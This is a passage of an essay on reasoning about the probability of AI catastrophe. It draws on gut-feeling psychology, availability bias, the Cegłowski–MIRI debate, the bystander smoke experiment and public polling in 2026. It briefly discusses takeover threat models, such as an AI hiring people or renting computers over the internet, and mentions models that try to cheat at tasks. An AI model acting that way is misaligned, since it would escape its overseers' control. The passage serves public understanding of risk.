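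For the donor in this example, the choice of rule may matter less than how effective the programme is. If the work also had a 0.7 in a billion chance of causing extinction for every $10,000 spent, her net gain would fall from eight lives to 2.4, and the health charity would be the better choice. If the programme were 100 times less effective than assumed, her donation would save only 0.08 expected lives. The government would still save 3,300 expected lives, more than enough to justify the expense, because it cannot save its citizens for $3,500 each. The donor could then prefer AI safety only by counting future generations, and her case would depend on a one in 100 billion chance of an astronomical gain.

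## Should how real a danger feels guide belief?

Every decision rule needs a probability. Many people never assign one to an AI catastrophe, because the idea strikes them as unreal. They may follow the argument, find no mistake in it, and still feel sure that it won't happen. Some treat that feeling as a reason to doubt the argument.

### Why the feeling might be evidence

An argument about the future contains only the considerations somebody thought to write down. A person's sense of what is plausible draws on everything she has seen, so she may notice that something is wrong before she can say what it is. Concrete detail is also often a sign that someone knows the facts firsthand. A witness to a car crash can usually say where the cars ended up, while someone who invented the crash may struggle with follow-up questions. If people who warn about AI cannot describe what would happen, it is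 reasonable to wonder how much they know.

In a 2023 essay on "predictable updating" about AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls accepting the arguments for years without feeling afraid. Nuclear war made him think of charred cities, and a pandemic made him think of hazmat suits, but for AI he could picture almost nothing. When he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute how to imagine AI killing people, the answer was "whirling knives". He thought at the time that his lack of fear might be an important signal. He still thinks that anyone who professes a belief without feeling it or acting on it should ask why. He also thinks that people who urge others to ignore their gut feelings may be trying to get past a useful defence.

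Experiments give the general idea some support. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) gave people seven seconds to guess how many words they could make in two minutes from a set of nine letters. For each set, half the participants guessed and the other half wrote down actual words. Across 16 sets, the average guess and the average number of words had a correlation of 0.96. In a similar test with categories such as flowers and Russian novelists, the correlation was 0.93. So people can tell quickly and accurately how easily things will come to mind. Since common things usually come to mind more easily than rare ones, this sense of ease is often a fair guide to how common something is.

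### Fear that comes only at close range

Carlsmith came to trust his gut feelings about AI less after noticing that they shifted when he saw things he had already expected. In April 2023 he read a paper in which 25 AI characters, placed in a simulated world resembling the game *The Sims*, organised a Valentine's Day party. He became more inclined to believe that we live in a computer simulation ourselves. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such experiments were coming, and he had agreed. New chatbots alarmed him in the same way, although he had long predicted that they would improve fast.

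Carlsmith concludes that gut reactions depend on having a thing in front of you, so people become frightened when the evidence arrives even if they knew it was coming. A young man can enlist knowing that some of his friends will probably die, and still be unprepared to watch it happen. Everyone knows that they will die, but a bad medical scan can change how a person lives. Carlsmith quotes Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, as saying that abstraction is a feature of our minds and not of the world. The Second World War, for example, was still abstract to people in 1935.

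If he is right, people will feel little fear of an unfamiliar future danger whether or not it is real, so their lack of fear is weak evidence that they are safe.

### Today's credence and tomorrow's

Someone who expects to be more frightened later has to square that with what she believes now. Let D be an AI catastrophe, and let E be something she will find out, such as that the next generation of AI is alarmingly capable. As with a safety report that might be flawed, her overall credence is a weighted average of the two cases:

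P(D) = P(E) × P(D | E) + P(not E) × P(D | not E)

If she will learn whether E is true and change her mind by the right amount, the two conditional probabilities are the credences she could hold afterwards. Her credence today must therefore equal the average of those two credences, each weighted by how likely she is to hold it.

Suppose you think there is an even chance that you will one day put your p(doom) at 50%. Even if it would otherwise fall to zero, the average is:

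0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 0% = 25%

If your credence in a danger is 10% now, you can consistently give at most a one in five chance to its ever reaching 50%. In general, the chance that your credence will ever grow by a factor of x can be no more than 1/x.

The rule is very demanding for people with extreme views. Carlsmith applies it to an AI risk estimate of about one in five million, which he attributes to Thorstad. Someone with that estimate can believe there is at most a one in 50,000 chance that she will ever put the risk at 1%. She therefore has to be almost certain that no future AI system or expert consensus will make her even slightly worried. (Thorstad has since called the figure too generous, and doubts that estimating AI risk makes sense at all.) The same limit applies to pessimists such as Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99.99% and so can believe there is at most a 1% chance that he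 will ever lower his estimate to 99%.

Carlsmith found that he had broken the rule himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built. He was therefore predicting that, faced with machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He realised that he would be far more scared than that. If he had expected to put the risk at 20% once such machines existed, his estimate should have been at least 13% (0.65 × 20%). He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

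Even so, you can sometimes predict which way your credence will probably move. In an example Carlsmith takes from Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile ahead, you will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your credence that you will die will rise to 10%. If you do see one, your credence will drop to zero, so the average is still 8%. Someone who thinks powerful AI is likely to arrive but unlikely to kill anyone is in a similar position, and should expect to become a little more worried as it gets closer. But a jump from 8% to 50% would mean that she had seen something surprising or that her first estimate was wrong.

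The argument is weakest where it assumes that a person's later judgement will be better than her present one. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane, but she should not raise her estimate now to match. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more, but he admits that this is a judgement call. A sceptic could say that being alarmed by a charming, talkative machine is more like the phobia than like learning something. That position is consistent, but it commits the sceptic to disregarding her own alarm when she feels it.

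The rule applies to a real audience at Harvard. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before a public talk and discussion on AI to 70% afterwards. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most, which could mean that they were hearing good arguments for the first time or that they were easier to sway. People whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence. The researchers took this as a sign of genuine learning, but a stirring speech could also raise both. A listener who knew beforehand that she would leave at 70%, and thought that estimate would be justified, should already have held it when she arrived.

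### What comes easily to mind

Tversky and Kahneman used the term "availability heuristic" for judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It works as long as nothing but frequency makes the examples easy to think of. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But it is easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it appeared twice as often in first place as in third.

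Fame has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged whether their list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names.

The same habit probably affects people's beliefs about what kills them. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study in which participants thought that accidents caused about as many deaths as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many people. They also thought that homicide was more common than suicide, though there were twice as many suicides. A likely reason is that people talk more about murders. When we are too afraid of dangers that make memorable stories, we also tend to worry too little about other dangers.

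When an event has no precedent, people have no examples to recall. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people then try to imagine how the event could happen. If they can't think of a plausible story, they consider the event nearly impossible, and if they think of one compelling story, they consider it likely. Tversky and Kahneman were speculating here, since their experiments all concerned things that can be counted. But they cite a study of flood plains that found residents were "prisoners of their experience". The worst flood people had recently seen seemed to limit the losses they thought worth planning for.

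This account can explain why AI catastrophe seems unreal to one person and certain to another. Someone who cannot think of a way for it to happen dismisses it, and someone who has read a gripping scenario may forget how many other ways things could go, but neither has learned much about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Strong feelings and small chances

Once an outcome feels real, people often stop paying attention to how likely it is. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) reports an experiment in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. To avoid losing the $20, the median payment was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid the shock, it was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. The same increase in probability multiplied the median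 payment by 18 for the loss of money, but raised it by less than half for the shock.

Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser found that a description alone can change how much people will pay to avoid a risk. They asked law students at Harvard and Chicago what they would pay to avoid a one in a million risk of cancer. According to Reason's *Fear Itself*, students who got only the question offered about $60 on average, while those who first read a gruesome account of the disease offered $210. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a one in a million chance of death is worth $10. The lowest amount above zero on the form was $25, so no student could have given that answer, and we can't tell much from the $60 average about whether the first group overreacted. But both groups were asked about the same risk, so only the description can explain the gap between them.

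People also ignore probability when they feel little emotion. In one study that Sunstein cites, people offered about the same for insurance whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in ten million. In another, they would pay little or nothing to insure against risks below some threshold, but far more than the expected loss for risks above it. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. That risk is one in four million per trip, but it adds up to about 1% over 40,000 trips.

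The share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then falls steadily as the memory fades. The chance of another earthquake does not follow that pattern, so people must be buying too little cover before the disaster, too much after it, or both.

### Rare events, described and experienced

How people learn about a rare event partly determines whether they make too much or too little of it. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) begins with parents and doctors who disagree about a vaccine. A parent who looks up the side effects reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. The doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children, probably without ever seeing a seizure.

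To test the difference, they gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the prizes and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, and each press showed one outcome. They could press each button as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money. The odds were the same for both groups.

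| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. The first row resembles the homeowner's decision about fire insurance, except that the certain loss is slightly smaller than the expected loss from the gamble. Most of the students who read the odds chose the certain loss, while most of those who relied on experience gambled.

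The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest. Small samples easily produce this result. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some event, they should see it twice on average, but about 390 will see it once or never, and only about 320 will see it more than twice. Students also gave more weight to what they had seen last, and a rare event is unlikely to be recent. The second half of their draws predicted 75% of their choices, and the first half only 59%.

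Psychologists disagree about how much of the gap is due to bad luck in sampling. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, discuss a rival team's argument that sampling error explains it, but maintain that people underweight rare events even beyond that. The dispute matters for dangers with long records, because if sampling error explains the whole gap, showing people the full record should close it. It matters less for human extinction, because everyone has experienced only days on which it did not happen, and that would be true whether the risk next year was zero or 5%.

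Reading about AI risk could push people the other way. A p(doom) in a headline describes a rare event, and in these experiments people who learned the odds from a description acted as if they gave rare events too much weight. So a reader may be too alarmed when she sees the number, and she may also be too calm after she puts the newspaper down.

### Stories about victims of AI

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward on whether vivid stories make people more worried about AI. Her team wrote short texts about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each text had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one text and rated their concern about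 AI risks before and after.

Concern rose after every text and ended up 0.06 points higher among people who had read about one victim, with a standard error of 0.03. The post doesn't give the length of the rating scale, but if it ran from 1 to 5, the effect would be 1.5% of the scale's range. The researchers could detect an effect that small only because they had so many readers. Readers found the stories about one victim more vivid, and in the team's statistical analysis this accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points. That part is less certain, because the team randomly assigned which story people read but couldn't assign how vivid they found it.

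The most compelling text was about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one about an imagined future event. The others came from news reports. Detail can be a sign that a writer knows the facts, but writers can also invent it, and readers still respond to it. A commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* objected that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also come to understand something true.

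Studies of charity suggest that feelings about a single victim may not change what people do. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), pictures and descriptions of one child made people more emotional, but in three experiments they had no detectable effect on willingness to donate. In a fourth, people were less willing to donate after a personal letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer than after a description of the hospital's work. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) also found no advantage for appeals about one victim over appeals about many.

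*The As-If Machine*, published in October 2026, reports an experiment that separated feeling from opinion more sharply. Researchers used AI to write scenarios about American science funding tailored to each reader. These readers averaged 7.6 on a nine-point scale of how much the issue affected them personally, compared with 5.7 for a placebo group. The groups differed by 0.8 standard deviations on an index of how close the issue felt, but by only about 0.09 on an index of attitudes to science funding. People can evidently come to feel that a risk is close without changing their minds much about what to do.

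Extinction is harder to feel as a real danger because nobody can point to a victim. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. To mobilise the public, they recommend talking about familiar harms instead. That may be good advice for a campaign, but how people respond to a message doesn't show how likely extinction is.

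*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about existential risk remained just as worried about present harms such as discrimination. This contradicts the fear of Shendruk and other critics that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. According to the University of Zurich, people were more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

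### When a feeling deserves weight

A feeling that a danger is unreal counts against the danger only if people would feel that way more often about imaginary dangers than about real ones. Suppose you put some unprecedented danger at 10% before consulting your feelings. Suppose also that 95% of imaginary dangers of this kind would feel unreal to you, and so would 90% of real ones. If this one feels unreal, your credence should become:

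(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

The feeling has hardly changed anything. Now take an experienced nurse who is looking at a patient with a 10% chance of being in serious trouble, and say that she feels at ease about 90% of patients who are fine but only 20% of those who are not. If she feels at ease about this one, the chance of trouble falls to:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 2.4%

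These percentages are invented, but they show what the two sides disagree about. A defender of gut feeling has to argue that real unprecedented dangers usually feel real in advance. If only 60% of them felt unreal, the first answer would drop from 9.5% to 6.6%, which is still far too high to treat as zero.

The nurse's feelings can be this informative because she has seen many patients and soon found out how each one did. Tversky and Kahneman's participants had similar practice. Before the main test, in which they guessed how many words they could make, they tried six problems where they guessed and then immediately made the words. Hertwig and colleagues cite a study in which doctors made good use of how often they had seen a disease in their own patients, but poor use of the same kind of information when it was given as a printed number.

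Even experienced judgement becomes unreliable when events are rare enough. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure that the vaccine causes in one child in 14,000. Her feeling that the vaccine is safe would be almost the same if it never caused seizures. She needs the published rate to judge the risk, and so do the parents, who may be picturing the seizure.

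People who work with AI models every day get quick feedback on what the models can do, so their hunches about whether the next one will manage some task, or try to cheat at it, may be good evidence. They get no such feedback on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Experience hasn't trained a researcher's dread or an executive's confidence about that question, so it is better to ask what they have observed than how strongly they feel.

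Feelings can still prompt a useful check. Someone who finds a scenario absurd can look for the step that makes it seem so, and she may find a real flaw. If she finds none, and her only remaining objection is that nothing like it has ever happened, she should account for that in her estimate of its probability if she hasn't already.

### The cost of making yourself feel it

Carlsmith thinks people can correct real mistakes by trying to feel the dangers they believe in, so that their emotions match their estimates, but he warns that making horrors vivid is not always productive. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student's reply to his essay, describes what happened when the risk from AI and the certainty of his own death began to feel real to him. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work and put off his exams. He also thought less clearly and became worse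 at judging which causes mattered most.

He did examine his beliefs about AI more closely and thinks this somewhat improved his views on AI safety, but he considers the gain small and not worth the harm to him. This is a single case, and he had a history of obsessive rumination and was facing other difficulties at the time. He had also always been good at acting on beliefs he did not feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them. He recommends that people like this keep the belief without trying to feel it.

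## Should other people's reactions guide belief?

Someone who does not trust her own sense of whether a danger is real can consider what sort of people believe in it, or whether anyone around her is acting as if it exists. People have dismissed AI catastrophe both because its believers seemed odd and because everyone else seemed calm. Other people's reactions are often good evidence, but how good depends on what caused them.

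### Visitors in robes

The best-known case for judging a belief by its believers is *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb that October and published on his site, Idle Words. He asks his listeners to imagine that strangers in funny robes come to the door and say that a UFO will visit the Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare. The listeners question the strangers for an hour, find nothing wrong with their case, and end up believing it more strongly than they have ever believed anything.

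If you take the inside view and judge the claim by the content of its arguments, you should join them. If you take the outside view, you ignore the content and consider the form and context. These people wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in your experience suggests a cult. They will have a brilliant argument for ignoring that too, but that argument is also part of the inside view.

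Cegłowski thinks warnings about superintelligent AI look much the same from outside. The believers expect a godlike being that will either make them immortal or destroy them. They feel they must act at once, and they need money. By multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, they convince themselves that no other problem is worth working on. He says people under communism heard a similar excuse for their poor living conditions, that the world had to be fixed first.

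He thinks intelligence is no protection, because clever people, himself included, can follow a long chain of abstract reasoning to a preposterous conclusion and feel sure of it. In his twenties he used to drive home through the forests of Vermont at night, listening to radio interviews with conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Reading about AI takeover gives him the same feeling.

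### When being convinced is no evidence

Cegłowski found support in Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which first appeared in 2013. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's revised history of the ancient world and thought it was obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which did too. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks. Each had overwhelming evidence for his own theory, but the theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis, another to a shift in the Earth's orbit.

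Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so he now believes what professors of archaeology believe. If someone shows him a brilliant new argument about the Bronze Age, he agrees that it makes complete sense but does not change his mind.

This is correct as a matter of probability. If false theories sound as convincing to you as true ones, then finding a theory convincing should not change your credence in it. Alexander thinks most people should treat most strange arguments this way, because otherwise any con man or extremist could talk them into anything. Even the cleverest people he knows don't act on some arguments they can't refute, such as Pascal's mugging.

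He limits this advice to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and he still trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. He is also glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because only they can discover that a basic, widely accepted belief is wrong. A person who refuses to be moved by an argument keeps the credence she started with, which need not be zero. If she thought an AI catastrophe had a 2% chance before she met anyone in robes, she should still think so after they leave.

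### Does a good argument make appearances irrelevant?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, replied to Cegłowski in January 2017 in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. MIRI had a stake in the debate, since its work depends on people taking the danger seriously. MIRI accepts that a claim deserves less belief if the person making it looks like a crank, but only until you have examined the argument. After that, the person's appearance should hardly matter, because the argument "screens off" that evidence.

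Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that one in ten unusual warnings is true. True warnings have a strong case behind them 80% of the time, and false ones 5% of the time. Strong cases tend to attract sensible people, so people in robes bring only 10% of the warnings with a strong case, but 50% of the others. The chance that a true warning comes from people in robes is then:

0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.18

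For a false warning, the same sum gives 0.48. When visitors in robes arrive, and before they have explained themselves, the chance that their warning is true is:

(0.10 × 0.18) / (0.10 × 0.18 + 0.90 × 0.48) = 4%

Now two people listen to the visitors. One is an expert who can always tell a strong case from a weak one. The other is easily persuaded and finds 90% of strong cases convincing, but also 80% of weak ones.

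| Chance that the warning is true | Visitors in robes | Visitors in ordinary clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Before hearing the case | 4% | 15% |
| The expert finds the case strong | 64% | 64% |
| The easily persuaded listener is convinced | 4.2% | 16% |

Once an expert has found the case strong, the robes no longer matter, because among strong cases they are equally common whether the warning is true or false. MIRI is therefore right about people who can assess the argument. Cegłowski is right about people who cannot, because an hour of persuasion gives them almost no new evidence, and the robes matter about as much as they did at the door.

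It is hard to know which kind of person you are, since Velikovsky's readers presumably felt they were following the evidence. But Alexander's experience suggests that you belong in the last row if you are convinced by several theories that cannot all be true.

The example started from a probability of one in ten, which is far too high for a UFO. Starting from one in a million, even the expert who finds a strong case ends up at only about 16 in a million. You can therefore send the visitors away because of what you already know about UFOs, without having to distrust your own reasoning.

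Screening off can also fail for an expert, because it works only if the argument contains everything relevant she could have learned from the speaker's appearance. A mathematical proof does, but visitors who say the UFO has sent them messages are asking her to trust them, and their robes are relevant to whether she should. Warnings about AI include both kinds of claim. Anyone with the right training can check a published experiment, but when a researcher reports what his colleagues fear in private, his honesty and motives still matter, however well he argues.

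### The track record of strange claims

MIRI also complains that outside-view objections are too easy to make against unusual claims that are correct. Suppose the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives. Anyone relying on the outside view would have dismissed him, because hardly anyone in history could truthfully say that. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others before them had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost. When claims are easy to test, we can miss every "first" and correct ourselves later, but we could not correct ourselves after extinction.

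This is a good reason not to stop at the outside view, but the outside view is useful even if it can't pick out Borlaug. If 1,000 people predict that they will save a billion lives and one of them does, then one in 1,000 is a sensible credence in each prediction before anyone has looked at the reasons for it, and it would be a mistake to round that down to zero.

The answer also depends on which earlier claims you compare the new one with. Predictions that the world will suddenly be transformed have a terrible record, as MIRI acknowledges, while scientists' warnings have a mixed one. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, recalls growing up afraid of nuclear war, overpopulation, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. Most of the worst predictions did not come true. Better food production, birth control and the growth of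 cities mostly defused the "population bomb". It would be odd to count the ozone hole as a false alarm, because the danger was real and governments largely dealt with it by treaty.

### What happened to the technical objections

Before he turned to the believers, Cegłowski gave a list of objections to the argument itself. Progress in AI has overtaken several of them:

- He expected a new mind to need a long childhood, perhaps decades, because it would have to learn from people at human speed. Developers now train a model in months and can copy it as often as they like.
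- He observed, correctly, that AI was succeeding by pouring huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks. He saw no way to make such systems better short of retraining them on more data. Developers have since found others, such as letting models practise problems by trial and error, and systems descended from those networks now solve open problems in mathematics.
- He argued that an AI on a server would have to talk people into doing things for it, and that even Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier. MIRI replied that an internet connection is enough to trade shares, rent computers or hire someone to catch the cat. AI agents now routinely use the web and run programs.

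Other objections remain open, since nobody has yet tested them on a machine much more capable than people. Cegłowski doubted that greater intelligence would win a conflict, and cited the Australian soldiers who failed to wipe out the emus in the 1930s. He also thought a complex mind would have complex motives, and might prefer writing poems about paper clips to turning people into them. MIRI answered that a corporation is complex too, but can still pursue profit above all.

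One of his objections is a reason to worry more. He said we cannot even build a secure webcam, so he doubted we could program safe values into a mind that keeps redesigning itself. MIRI agreed, and took this as a reason to build systems with limited tasks, so that designers would not have to get everything right the first time.

None of this refutes Cegłowski's social argument. Someone in 2016 who could not assess the case for AI risk had good reason to be wary of eloquent strangers, whether or not those strangers turned out to be right about how capable AI would become. They could also be right about AI's capabilities and wrong that it will kill everyone. But the outside view is supposed to consider track records, and the people Cegłowski mocked deserve some credit for expecting powerful AI when he did not. The people raising the concern have also changed. In 2017 MIRI could already list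 well-known computer scientists who shared its concern, and by September 2026 the list included 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society.

His criticism of what the belief does to people has held up better. He warned that those who expected a superintelligence to take over would use that as a reason to gain power first, and his favourite example was Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI. Nielsen similarly argues that making AI systems behave makes them easier to sell, which speeds up the development that the people doing this work fear. These are good reasons to watch what worried people do with money and influence, but they have little bearing on whether the danger is real. As MIRI put it, nobody should set the nuclear security budget by how impressed they are with the temperament of Leo Szilard, who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

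### Smoke in the waiting room

People also judge a danger by whether anyone else is worried. Latane and Darley (1968) tested how this affects them in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They asked Columbia University students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room. After a few minutes, smoke started coming through a wall vent. The researchers waited to see whether anyone would report it, and ended the experiment after six minutes if nobody had.

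| People in the room | Reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students, none of them actors | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If students in groups of three had behaved as they did alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In five of the eight groups, the students sat coughing and no one reported it.

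Students who stayed put said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Latane and Darley's preferred explanation is that each student tried to appear calm while looking at the others to find out whether anything was wrong, and everyone mistook the others' apparent calm for a sign of safety.

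The experiment was small, and all of the students were young men at one university. But its rates can give a rough idea of how much the calm of other people is worth. Suppose that smoke like this has a 20% chance of meaning danger, and that nobody ever reports harmless smoke. If two people had each examined it alone and decided to stay, the chance of danger would fall to:

(0.20 × 0.25²) / (0.20 × 0.25² + 0.80) ≈ 1.5%

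If they had been watching each other, their calm would mean much less. Taking five in eight as the chance that such a group sits still when there is danger, the result is:

(0.20 × 0.625) / (0.20 × 0.625 + 0.80) ≈ 13.5%

The room looks the same in both cases.

### The missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* announced. Most fire alarms are false, so smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is. Yet people who ignore the smoke will leave when an alarm rings. Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of embarrassment. Nobody looks foolish for leaving after an alarm, because it creates common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows there may be a fire, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on.

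He argued that nothing would do the same for AI as capable as people, because every sign of its approach would be open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for instance, people mostly learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

Experts can't be relied on to see a breakthrough coming either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively gave answers, one of which was unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything.

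Wright and Fermi are not a fair sample, since Yudkowsky chose them because their predictions were wrong. He concedes that people also said "fifty years" when the invention really was fifty years off. His examples show that feeling an invention is far off is poor evidence of when it will arrive, but they don't show that it is close.

He then predicted that there would be no undisputed sign ten, five or two years before such AI arrived. He also predicted that any general panic would come by coincidence, set off by something like a Hollywood film, and would concern fairly trivial dangers.

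The alarm of September 2026 did not fit the prediction about panic. It began with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, not with a film, and it concerned human extinction at a time of very fast progress in AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that by the end of the month, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

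The prediction that there would be no undisputed sign has held up so far. Informed people still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100, and they disagree about dates. Americans would like to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. Nobody knows when such AI will arrive, so nobody can yet tell whether the alarm came in time.

Embarrassment also explains less than Yudkowsky supposed. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes people who read the September warnings and opened a chatbot within the hour. It cites a survey from October 2025, almost a year earlier, in which 53% of American adults already thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. People are unlikely to be embarrassed by a fear that newspapers report most people share. A simpler explanation is that they can do little about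 the risk. A student in the waiting room could report the smoke to someone in the corridor, but a person who gives up her chatbot has almost no effect on the risk, so her continued use of it is poor evidence that she doesn't believe the warning.

Grace (2021), replying to Yudkowsky, doubted that even real fire alarms work as he described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks groups usually change their minds gradually, as evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few people speak early and risk looking silly. In her view, fear of embarrassment makes this slower than it should be but does not prevent it.

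The events of 2026 fit her account better. One researcher spoke out at some personal sacrifice, others followed, and within days a senator was calling on the country to "pump the brakes", as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported. This doesn't show that the process is fast enough.

Whichever account is right, it helps to imagine, as Yudkowsky suggests, that everyone shared your estimate of the danger and agreed that some precaution was the right response. If you would then feel quite differently about taking it, your hesitation was about other people rather than the probability.

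### When agreement means something

Agreement can mislead even when nobody is embarrassed. Suppose a danger is as likely to be real as not, and each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. People announce their opinions one after another. If the first two both say "safe", the third should also say "safe", even if her own clue points to danger, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from the third's answer, so he and everyone after him are in the same position as she was. Economists call this an information cascade.

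A hundred people may say "safe" even though only two of them have added any evidence, in which case the chance that they are right is about 84%. If ten people had reached the same opinion independently, the chance would be 99.98%. But if the clues were right only half the time, even a million independent opinions would be no better than a coin toss.

People don't seem to form their opinions about AI independently. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups had seen the same AI systems released, so if each person had weighed that evidence alone, the two groups should have moved in roughly the same direction. Many people are probably taking their cue from their own side. This doesn't show which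 side is right, but it means that a poll of thousands contains far fewer than thousands of separate judgements. Language models whose risk estimates resemble the surveys they learned from also add few separate judgements.

Experts have this problem too. Nielsen spent months talking to people about the risk and rarely saw anyone change their mind about whether it was large or small unless their friends did. Many, he writes, choose a position by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest". He contrasts this with physics, where the evidence soon forced almost everyone to accept that moving clocks run slow, however strange it seemed. He doesn't blame the people involved, because he thinks three features of the subject make a decisive argument almost impossible:

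1. The most convincing case for extinction would be a detailed method of causing it, and publishing one would create the danger.
2. A sufficiently convincing warning would lead people to prevent the disaster, so it would never come true.
3. If a human can describe a route to extinction in detail, it does not require superhuman intelligence, so the description cannot show what a superintelligence would add.

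If Nielsen is right, we should expect vague warnings and inconclusive rebuttals whether or not the danger is real. Vague warnings would then be weak evidence against the danger, and few people could always recognise a strong case, as the expert in the table does. Nielsen thinks the risk is large enough to take very seriously.

### Deferring to experts

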